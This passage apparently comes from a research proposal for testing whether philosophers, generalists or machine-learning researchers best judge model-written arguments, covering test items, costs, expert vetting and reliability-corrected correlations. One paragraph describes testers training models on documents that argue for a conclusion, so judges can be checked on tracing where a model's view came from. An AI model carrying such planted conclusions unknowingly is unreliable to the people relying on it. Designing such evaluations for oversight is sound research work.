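| Repeats | 10 of the essays two weeks later, reordered or restyled | Giving about the same grade |
| Twins | 10 pairs of bad arguments, one on each side of an issue | Rejecting both equally |
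| Forecasts | 20 objections to new essays | Probabilities close to what two panels decide |
| Ethics test | 60 questions about theories, objections and replies | Knowing the field |

Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so the main test would take each participant around ten hours and the whole study perhaps 17. With 120 participants, the study would take about 2,000 hours and cost roughly $200,000 at $100 an hour, not including the cost of writing the material.

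Writing the material is the difficult part. Philosophers from opposed schools should check every item, and the researchers should keep an item only if the philosophers agree that its intact version is sound and its broken version isn't. None of these philosophers should take the test. The arguments should be unfamiliar, to answer Rini's objection that philosophers may report old opinions on questions that other people have to think through.

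Half the essays in the main test should be about ethics and half about other subjects, such as time or personal identity. If philosophers beat generalists by the same margin on both halves, and few of those philosophers specialise in ethics, they probably have a general skill. If ethicists lead only on the ethics half, they are probably relying on their knowledge of ethics.

A test made only of essays would be unfair to machine-learning researchers, whose advantage is in finding out where a model's conclusion came from. The test should also include a few items that let judges question the model and ask for more samples before they decide. The people running the test would train these models themselves, some of them on documents that argue for the conclusion, so that they know the right answer.

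The researchers use the separate ethics test to check whether judging arguments and knowing ethics are different skills. Noise in the scores lowers the correlation between any two tests, so the researchers have to correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other). If both tests have a reliability of 0.75 and people's scores correlate at 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.6. With 120 people, the margin of error would run from about 0.4 to 0.8. A result like that would show that the two skills overlap a good deal but aren't the same.

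The researchers should calculate the correlation between the two tests within each group and then combine the results. If philosophers did better than everyone else on both tests, the pooled scores would correlate even if knowing more ethics made no difference among philosophers. The researchers should also give everyone a general reasoning test, because able people tend to do well on everything, and that alone could produce a correlation of 0.6.

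A corrected figure close to 1 would count against hiring judges who know no ethics, while one near 0 would support hiring them, provided they also did well on the ethics half of the essays.
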